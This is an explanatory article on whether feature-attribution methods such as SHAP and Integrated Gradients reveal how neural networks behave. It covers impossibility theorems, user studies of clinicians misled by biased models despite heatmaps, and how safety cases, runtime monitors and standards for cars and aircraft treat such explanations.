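A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. One who always chooses the first description gets 1 and 0. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no rule based on the scores can exceed this total under four conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
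- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole network.
- The possible networks include some that fit either description near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The feature is continuous, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

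Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof does not cover the conditional value function, although they expect a similar result for it.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a car has only a radar, whose reading r is 0.5, and the user asks what happens between 0.4 and 0.6. With a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the radar's score at f(0.5) − f(0). Between 0.4 and 0.6, a rising network outputs r and a falling network outputs 1 − r, so both output 0.5 at r = 0.5. Below 0.4, either network's output can run in a straight line to any value at r = 0.

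| Output at r = 0 | Radar's score, rising network | Radar's score, falling network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The radar reading can have a positive relevance score whether the network brakes harder or less hard as the reading rises. It can also have a score of 0 in both cases, so a score of 0 does not show that the network ignores the radar. Networks that behave identically near the input being explained can have different scores.

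For several features, the proof builds the network as a sum of one-feature functions, and linearity lets it handle each feature separately. For any local behaviour and any score, some network has that behaviour and receives that score. So for each of the two descriptions, there is a network that fits it and whose scores are all 0. Because the user's rule receives the same scores in both cases, it chooses the first description with the same probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most p and its sensitivity at most 1 − p.

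Every complete and linear method that uses the same baseline fails on these two networks, so agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients does not establish how a network behaves.

The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later papers misreport it as a conflict among axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

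Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this false inference in practice. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

### How often the scores mislead

The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores could still be informative about most networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the scores mislead in a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for certain baselines with a mean of zero, the score and the slope have opposite signs in a quarter to a half of the models. For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which is true of 31% of the models.

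They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict these results from the relevance scores.

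SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but all the methods performed about as well as guessing on images. The image result is little evidence about heatmaps of larger regions, because each feature was a single pixel and the software estimated SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels.

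The gradient has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is correct for sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can be wrong about them. For example, the either-sensor network's gradients at (1, 1) are zero, and small changes there do leave its output the same.

### Correlated features and retraining

A different problem arises when engineers train the same network again. Caraker and colleagues study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores, when some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define three desirable properties:

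- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

"Complete" here does not refer to scores adding up to the output. "Faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, which may themselves misrepresent the network.

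No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two networks that differ in which of two features they rely on more. Suppose that the radar and camera agree in every recording, and that training sometimes produces a network that uses only the radar and sometimes one that uses only the camera. Both networks pass every test on those recordings. A complete ranking has to put one sensor first, and a stable ranking has to put the same sensor first for both networks. The ranking is then unfaithful to the network that uses only the other sensor.

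The proof requires that such a pair of models exists. Caraker and colleagues show that one does if the two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the two inputs of a trained model gives another model with the same expected error and swapped scores. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, but rankings still change in practice. When Caraker and colleagues retrained gradient-boosted trees with different random seeds, the rankings were unstable on 68% of 77 public datasets.

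It is unclear how much the true effects of two features must differ before their ranking becomes stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, reversals stopped when the true effects were 1.1 and 0.9, a difference of 0.2. In another with the same correlation, the reversal rate was still 40% when the effects differed by 0.5.

The proposed remedy is to train several models with different seeds and average the sizes of their SHAP scores. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the reversal rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. To keep it below 5%, Caraker and colleagues estimate that engineers need about

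2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of their difference from one model to another. If the gap is half a standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For two measurements of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset, the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models.

Averaged scores are not complete, because interchangeable features end up tied, and they no longer explain any particular model. In the example with two single-sensor networks, the radar and the camera each average 0.5, although neither network uses both. If the car has the camera-only network, mud on the lens stops it from braking, but the averaged scores don't show this. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend that people debugging a deployed model also report its own scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

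An accident investigator can accept a ranking that changes with retraining, because only the network in the car matters. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its network cannot assume that an old ranking still applies to the new version.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Planted cues can show whether a heatmap reveals a known shortcut, but engineers often don't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as the cue.

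To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as a shortcut network if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. In a normal network, fewer than 10% switched for any cue.

They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity index described earlier. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the ideal map highlights only the tag.

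| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that people can find the tag in the heatmaps if they already suspect it. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the last row shows that the heatmaps also partly highlight the tag when the network does not rely on it.

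The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has no images containing it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this engineer. Their figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, because the other methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two networks. But an engineer usually has just one network, with no normal version to compare it with, and the heatmaps of two normal networks could also differ.

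This test is strict because its images contain no tag. Clustering heatmaps revealed a source tag on horse pictures that the researchers had not planted, but the tag was present in the images they examined. Unknown shortcuts are therefore easier to find if they are visible and appear in the inspected images. The blurred background was hard to detect even for researchers who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for the shortcut networks.

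| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures reliance on a concept defined in advance | 3 | 2 |

Explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but only the TCAV group clearly rejected the networks that relied on shortcuts, and only when warned. TCAV can test for a shortcut only after someone has defined it as a concept.

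*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation method on this task.

People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, so reassuring scores from a company with an interest in the result need an independent check.

### Testing the behaviour directly

An engineer who wants to know how the output changes when a feature changes can change the feature and run the network. Two forward passes are enough to measure how changing a camera reading to a particular value affects the braking score. To cover a range of readings, the engineer can sample many values. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, any sizeable effect must extend over a range of values, so random sampling will eventually find it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that their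 theorem still applies to complete and linear methods under such a limit.

Direct testing takes many more queries when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels. Suppose the output can change no faster than the pixels do, and an engineer wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 queries, the engineer can detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so at the same rate, 20 pixels would take well over 100 million.

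Restricting the type of model can also prevent the theorems from applying, but simplicity alone is not enough. In a linear model, all the common methods recover the effect of a change exactly. The theorems still apply to neural additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, because the networks in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues have this form. However, an engineer can plot each function and read off its behaviour without using relevance scores. Designers could also build a braking network whose score never falls when a sensor reading rises, so that the direction of the effect is known in advance.

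The collinearity theorem does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training can produce only one model, or if the training procedure is designed to favour some features over others. Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable, but a different seed might reverse it.

Relevance scores can still suggest what to test. Adebayo and colleagues recommend checking for a visible shortcut by computing the scores on images that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue favours. If a pedestrian detector's heatmap highlights the stripes of a crossing, an engineer can remove the stripes from the image and see whether the network still detects the person. That test is useful even if the heatmap was wrong. If the heatmap does not highlight the stripes, the engineer still has to test pedestrians away from crossings, because a car will encounter them.

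## What people do with the explanations

Engineers can follow up a heatmap with further tests, but doctors and drivers usually have to act on a network's output without testing it further. An explanation could help them recognize which outputs to reject. Researchers can test this by giving some people the output alone and others the output with an explanation.

### A biased model with and without heatmaps

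*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

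Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, then six more with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six and from deliberately biased models for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as these patients' low bone density. Clinicians could therefore have noticed that the model was relying on the wrong evidence.

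The table gives the change in diagnostic accuracy from the unaided 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly worsened the harm or undone more than half of it. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that clinicians also chose the correct treatment less often with biased predictions, down from 70.3% of the time without AI to 55.1%, whether or not they saw explanations.

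The software showed a heatmap only when the model scored a diagnosis at 50 or more out of 100, so clinicians had no heatmap to warn them when a score was wrongly below 50. The survey also included no radiologists, who have more practice at reading X-rays, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. But the researchers had made the bias obvious, and a subtler one would probably be harder to spot.

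### Small average gains

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments from 27 articles on classification tasks. Predictions with explanations improved participants' scores by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 compared with predictions alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). A gain of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

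Explanations based on feature relevance gave a gain of 0.11 over predictions alone. Across all types of explanation, the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in studies with a low risk. The true average benefit may therefore be close to zero.

Results in medicine vary more than this average suggests. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no difference and two found a decline. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

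Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a more favourable result in *AutoAnalysis*, for which they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more from AI, relative to working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and the experiments with and without explanations may also have differed in their tasks or AI systems. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

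### Accuracy, reliance and trust

If people make more accurate decisions with explanations, that does not show they have become better at rejecting a model's wrong outputs. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 72 + 5 = 77 cases. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 81 + 2 = 83 cases. But they now accept eight of the ten wrong answers instead of five. This is overreliance, and in a safety-critical system the three extra errors may be the ones that cause harm.

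Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation tested. With the most effective type, a box around the suspicious area and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and 20% were partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation, so some of the ranking could be due to differences between the cases.

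*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy, reliance and trust separately. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations used pictures and heatmaps to compare parts of each image with similar parts of training images.

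| Average | Alone | With estimates | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Weight of advice measures how far clinicians moved from their first estimate towards the model's. If a clinician first says 200 days, the model predicts 220 and the clinician then says 213, the weight is 13/20 = 0.65. Clinicians rely on the model appropriately if they do so when it is more accurate than they are, and not when it is less accurate.

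The rise in confidence was the only statistically significant change between the last two columns. The explanations made clinicians more confident in their estimates, but the estimates did not become measurably more accurate, although a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate improvement. Individual reactions also differed widely. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing the explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' average at any stage.

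Trust is easier to measure than reliance because researchers can ask people about it. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, relevance scores, counterfactual examples and rules all increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. Jackson and colleagues found that trust and related attitudes rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. Lower trust can be a good result if the explanation accompanies wrong advice, as it did in two of those studies.

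Clinicians' stated opinions of a system may also differ from how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 medical imaging studies and finds that relevance-based explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. A manufacturer therefore cannot use a satisfaction survey to show that heatmaps help people catch errors.

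### Why people follow wrong outputs

People often follow wrong automated advice even without an explanation. Researchers call this tendency automation bias and first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

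An explanation could increase overreliance through confirmation bias if people who have already seen the prediction look mainly for evidence that supports it. Time pressure could have a similar effect by leaving them no time to check. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links overreliance and confirmation bias to highly reassuring explanations and to time pressure, based on three studies. This association does not separate the effects of the two factors. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to vary the time limit and the explanation independently.

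People may also take a heatmap in the right place as proof of correct reasoning. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image a model relied on, but not what it detected there. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lungs on an X-ray, so a heatmap over the cloudy area fits either diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues did not isolate this effect, because they varied whether clinicians saw a heatmap but not which area it highlighted. Their biased models' heatmaps often highlighted the wrong area, and clinicians were still misled. A direct test would show people the same wrong prediction with the heatmap on either a plausible or an implausible area.

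The trials described here involved medical tasks or general classification tasks, so they are weak evidence about drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers, who may have only seconds to respond. Haag's meta-analysis measured accuracy but not decision time. In the ultrasound study, clinicians averaged 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A delay of 2.4 seconds would hardly matter for a scan, but a car at 100 km/h travels 67 metres in that time.

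Changing how a system presents its advice may reduce overreliance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites an experiment in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case deliberately. A system can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding inaccurate predictions partly restored the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions for respiratory failure. But it also made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. A driver might similarly take the absence of a warning to mean that the road is clear.

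### When explanations helped

Explanations can help people accept good advice. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians did slightly better with heatmaps than without them when the model was unbiased, though the intervals overlap. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations improved performance by increasing acceptance of correct recommendations. This benefit depends on how often the model is right. If Jabbour and colleagues' estimates held for a mix of their standard and biased predictions, the gains and losses with heatmaps would cancel out when about a third of the predictions were biased.

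*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an online experiment in which explanations also improved performance. The experiment randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with predictions, or with predictions and explanations. Participants could compare the AI's answer with the wording of the report and did not have to interpret an X-ray themselves.

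In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Some of them first saw an explanation of the AI's overall logic. These experts judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. Better decisions about when to use the AI are closer to what safety requires than a general increase in trust. However, the explanation was global, so the result does not show that a heatmap for each case would have the same effect.

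The successful cases do not establish a simple rule about whether explanations help experienced or inexperienced users more. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites another study by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which, when recommendations were uncertain, explanations helped only the experts. In several of the successful cases, the advice was correct or people could check it against something they understood.

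Some large improvements come from studies with weak designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But they had always read the same scans without heatmaps first, so familiarity with the scans could explain some or all of the improvement.

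### Engineers looking for a planted fault

In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a planted shortcut. They trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

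Nearly all the students found the fault, but the conditions were favourable. The snow was plainly visible, and the ten predictions included a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. The students also saw the same predictions twice, and no comparison group looked again without explanations. Adebayo and colleagues found that when shortcuts were less obvious, heatmaps only made people more cautious.

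The students who inspected SAFE's failure clusters usually identified the cause, but they chose it from a checklist. Neither that study nor the wolf study measured how often engineers find a fault that is neither listed in advance nor visible in the images.

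## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Engineers who have found and fixed a fault still have to convince people outside the project that the whole system is safe. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common layout with three kinds of element:

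- A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false.
- Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results or a proof.
- An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

For example, a detector may have found all 3,000 pedestrians in a test. This supports the claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 on the road, but only with an argument that the test conditions resembled those on the road. A reviewer who finds that argument weak can accept the test result and still reject the claim.

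A safety case supports a broad claim with narrower ones. For aircraft and nuclear plants, engineers derive the narrower claims from a detailed specification and from components that behave predictably. Lee and colleagues argue that this works less well for AI, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and because an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner's control. Safety cases for AI therefore depend more on statistics and comparison than on deduction. Lee and colleagues offer templates for these cases and sort the evidence into seven families, including tests, field data, expert judgement and formal methods. Their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders, so it does not show how well the templates would work for a car.

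### An argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera network detects a pedestrian. The manufacturer claims that the detector is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h. A much simplified safety case might rest on four narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | Test campaign | Whether the tests resemble the road |
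| It responds to people, not to their surroundings | Heatmap study | Whether relevance scores predict behaviour |
| Engineers have corrected the main causes of failure | Failure clustering | Whether the test set contained every important failure |
| Slight changes in the background do not hide a pedestrian | Sufficient-set proofs | Whether the proven range matches real disturbances |

The test campaign is the only one of the four that measures the miss rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a rule that Tan (2026) cites in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. With 3,000 pedestrians and no misses, the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A single miss would raise this limit to about 0.16%.

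The rule assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the car will drive, so 3,000 video frames of the same ten people do not qualify. The limit also applies only to the average over all conditions. If only 30 of the pedestrians appeared at night in the rain, the limit for rainy nights is about 10%. If mud covers the lens in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, a test with 3,000 encounters has a 74% chance of including no muddy lens. Retraining the network produces a new detector, which needs a new test.

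For the heatmap study, engineers might examine 500 detections and find that most of the relevance lies on the person in 480 of them. They can conclude from this that the detector responds to people only if they also assume that the relevance scores predict what the detector does when the surroundings change. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The sample also leaves out every pedestrian that the detector missed.

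The 480 reassuring heatmaps do not establish the claim. The other 20 may be more useful, because one confirmed shortcut is enough to refute it. If they highlight the stripes of a crossing, the engineers can erase the stripes from 1,000 images and use the number of detections that disappear as evidence.

Failure clustering, as in HUDD and SAFE, can show that engineers looked for common causes among the known failures. Suppose one cluster seems to contain people partly hidden by parked cars. To support a claim that they have corrected this cause, the engineers would need to test the network on new images of partly hidden people. Clustering cannot support the claim that there are no other causes, because it covers only failures in the test set.

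A sufficient-set proof is the strongest evidence of the four, but it may be the least closely connected to the requirement. Tan distinguishes the soundness of a checking program from the fidelity of the formula it checks. Suppose a verifier proves, for 500 randomly chosen images, that the detection stays the same if the pixels on the person are fixed and each of the other pixels changes by up to 1%. By the 3/n rule, the same should hold for at least 99.4% of images from that source. Within that range of changes, the proof is better evidence than any heatmap that the detector responds to people. But the requirement concerns shadows, rain and mud, which change pixels by far more than 1% and also fall on the person.

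The tests, heatmaps, clusters and proofs might all come from the same recordings. If none of those recordings was made through a muddy lens, the first three will miss any problem that mud causes, and the proofs will cover it only if their range is wide enough. A reviewer who treated the four results as independent support would overestimate the strength of the safety case.

Manufacturers also need a rule for inconclusive evidence. Tan demonstrates one in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the calculation had not met a precision standard set beforehand. The stress criteria therefore did not count as passed, and an engineer had to judge them. A manufacturer could similarly decide, before computing any heatmaps, which results would count against the detector.

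### Monitoring the network on the road

If engineers cannot strongly assure a component, the rest of the system can compensate. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who suggest a second, different system or a strongly assured guard that checks the component while it runs. For the pedestrian detector, the guard could be a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs so the car slows down.

One such monitor measures how far a vector of activations a lies from those seen in training:

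D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula takes the squared deviation along each principal component, divides it by the variance along that component and adds up the results, so an unusual value counts for more in a direction that normally varies little.

In the earlier example with 1,000 recordings, the variance was 0.495 along the sum of the two sensor readings and 0.005 along their difference. A plain obstacle, at (1, 1), gives D² = 0.5/0.495, or about 1. The muddy lens, at (1, 0), gives D² = 0.5/0.005 = 100, so the monitor easily detects it. If the engineers had first reduced the data to one principal component, the muddy lens would have landed exactly on the mean, with D² = 0, and the monitor would have scored it as less unusual than any normal recording.

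In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a similar monitor, which uses a separate mean for each class and combines the distances from several layers. They trained a classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed it pictures of house numbers. With a threshold at which 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm, the monitor detected 96.4% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a monitor based on the classifier's own confidence. However, the researchers tuned the combination of layers on some of the house-number images, and nobody can tune a monitor on an unforeseen fault. House numbers are also easier to tell from animals than images from a dirty lens are from images from a clean one.

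A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for a car. At 10 frames per second, the camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the monitor would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If 1 frame in 10,000 were unfamiliar, the monitor would correctly flag only three or four frames in that time. Requiring an alarm in several successive frames would help, but less than if errors were independent, because successive frames look alike and tend to cause the same error.

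A monitor can also look for unusual relevance patterns, but this can fail for the braking networks. Suppose normal recordings contain only empty roads and plain obstacles, and the monitor computes Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros.

| Network | Scores with a muddy lens | Normal recording with the same scores | Alarm | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-sensor | 1, 0 | None | Yes | Yes |
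| Both-sensors | 0, 0 | Empty road | No | No |

The monitor raises an alarm for the network that copes with the fault but not for the one that fails. Monitoring the ReLU in the network that uses both sensors works better for the muddy lens, because the ReLU's activation rises from its usual 0 to 1. But if the radar is dead, at (0, 1), the activation stays at 0, as it does on an empty road. Comparing the two sensor readings directly would detect both faults.

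The safety case therefore has to include measurements of how well the monitor detects the faults that matter, and an argument that the car's response to an alarm is safe. Slowing down, for example, may be reasonable on a city street but dangerous on a motorway.

### What certification experts expect

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) reports interviews with 15 people who had expertise in certification and in either AI or explainable AI. The interviewees said that explanations had helped them find errors, check whether a model was plausible during development and understand their data. Other projects had failed because the intended users could not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or because unstable methods gave results that nobody could reproduce. SHAP was a common choice because it is free and easy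 to use, although interviewees knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability.

The interviewees disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, either because performance thresholds already serve the purpose or because explanations of complex systems cannot be robust enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification should include a tool that uncovers defects early. Even they often described explanations as only a small piece of evidence, alongside testing, formal verification and human inspectors. Almost all interviewees thought explainability could not really be measured, or not without user studies.

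Two interviewees raised the problem that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation, however, can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier needs enough expertise to examine how the manufacturer produced it.

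Another interviewee pointed out that testers of ordinary software assume that one test case can represent a whole class of similar inputs. For a neural network, such classes are hard to find. Clusters of activations might suggest some, but engineers would still have to test several inputs from each cluster to see whether the network treats them alike.

The interviews show what informed people think, but not how common each view is. Fresz and colleagues recruited the participants through their own contacts, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers expected further interviews to add little because the main opinions converged, but the participants' similar backgrounds could also explain why their opinions converged.

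In a review that Fresz and colleagues cite, Kuznietsov and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. They consider explanation fundamental to trustworthy automated driving and identify five uses for it: interpretable designs, simpler surrogate models, monitoring, additional explanations for users, and validation. The review covers published methods, while the interviews also cover what happened when people tried to use such methods at work.

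### Standards for cars and aircraft

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine learning software to show that its decisions are based on relevant data and not on artefacts. A manufacturer can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion, but a heatmap study of a detector could formally meet it without showing how the detector behaves.

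Two newer documents deal specifically with AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for a structured assurance argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in safety functions more generally, but as a technical report it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its committee has been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on explanations. EASA, in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), asks applicants to list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, describe what each group needs and document the methods that meet those needs. Explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions heatmaps, pictures of activations and local approximations only as illustrations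 for image networks, and does not require any of them.

EASA also considers explanations impractical without learning assurance, its term for evidence about the data, the training and the verification of the model. Heatmaps therefore cannot make up for poor testing. The manufacturer has to revisit its choice of explanation methods if it uses the network for a new application, in a new installation or with a new development environment.

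Several of EASA's explainability objectives concern monitoring. The system has to check whether its inputs stay within the specified operating conditions, in range and distribution, and whether its outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. EASA sets no detection or false-alarm rate for these monitors. The system also has to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Investigators could rerun the network on the recorded inputs, changing one reading at a time, and would learn more from this than from a stored heatmap.

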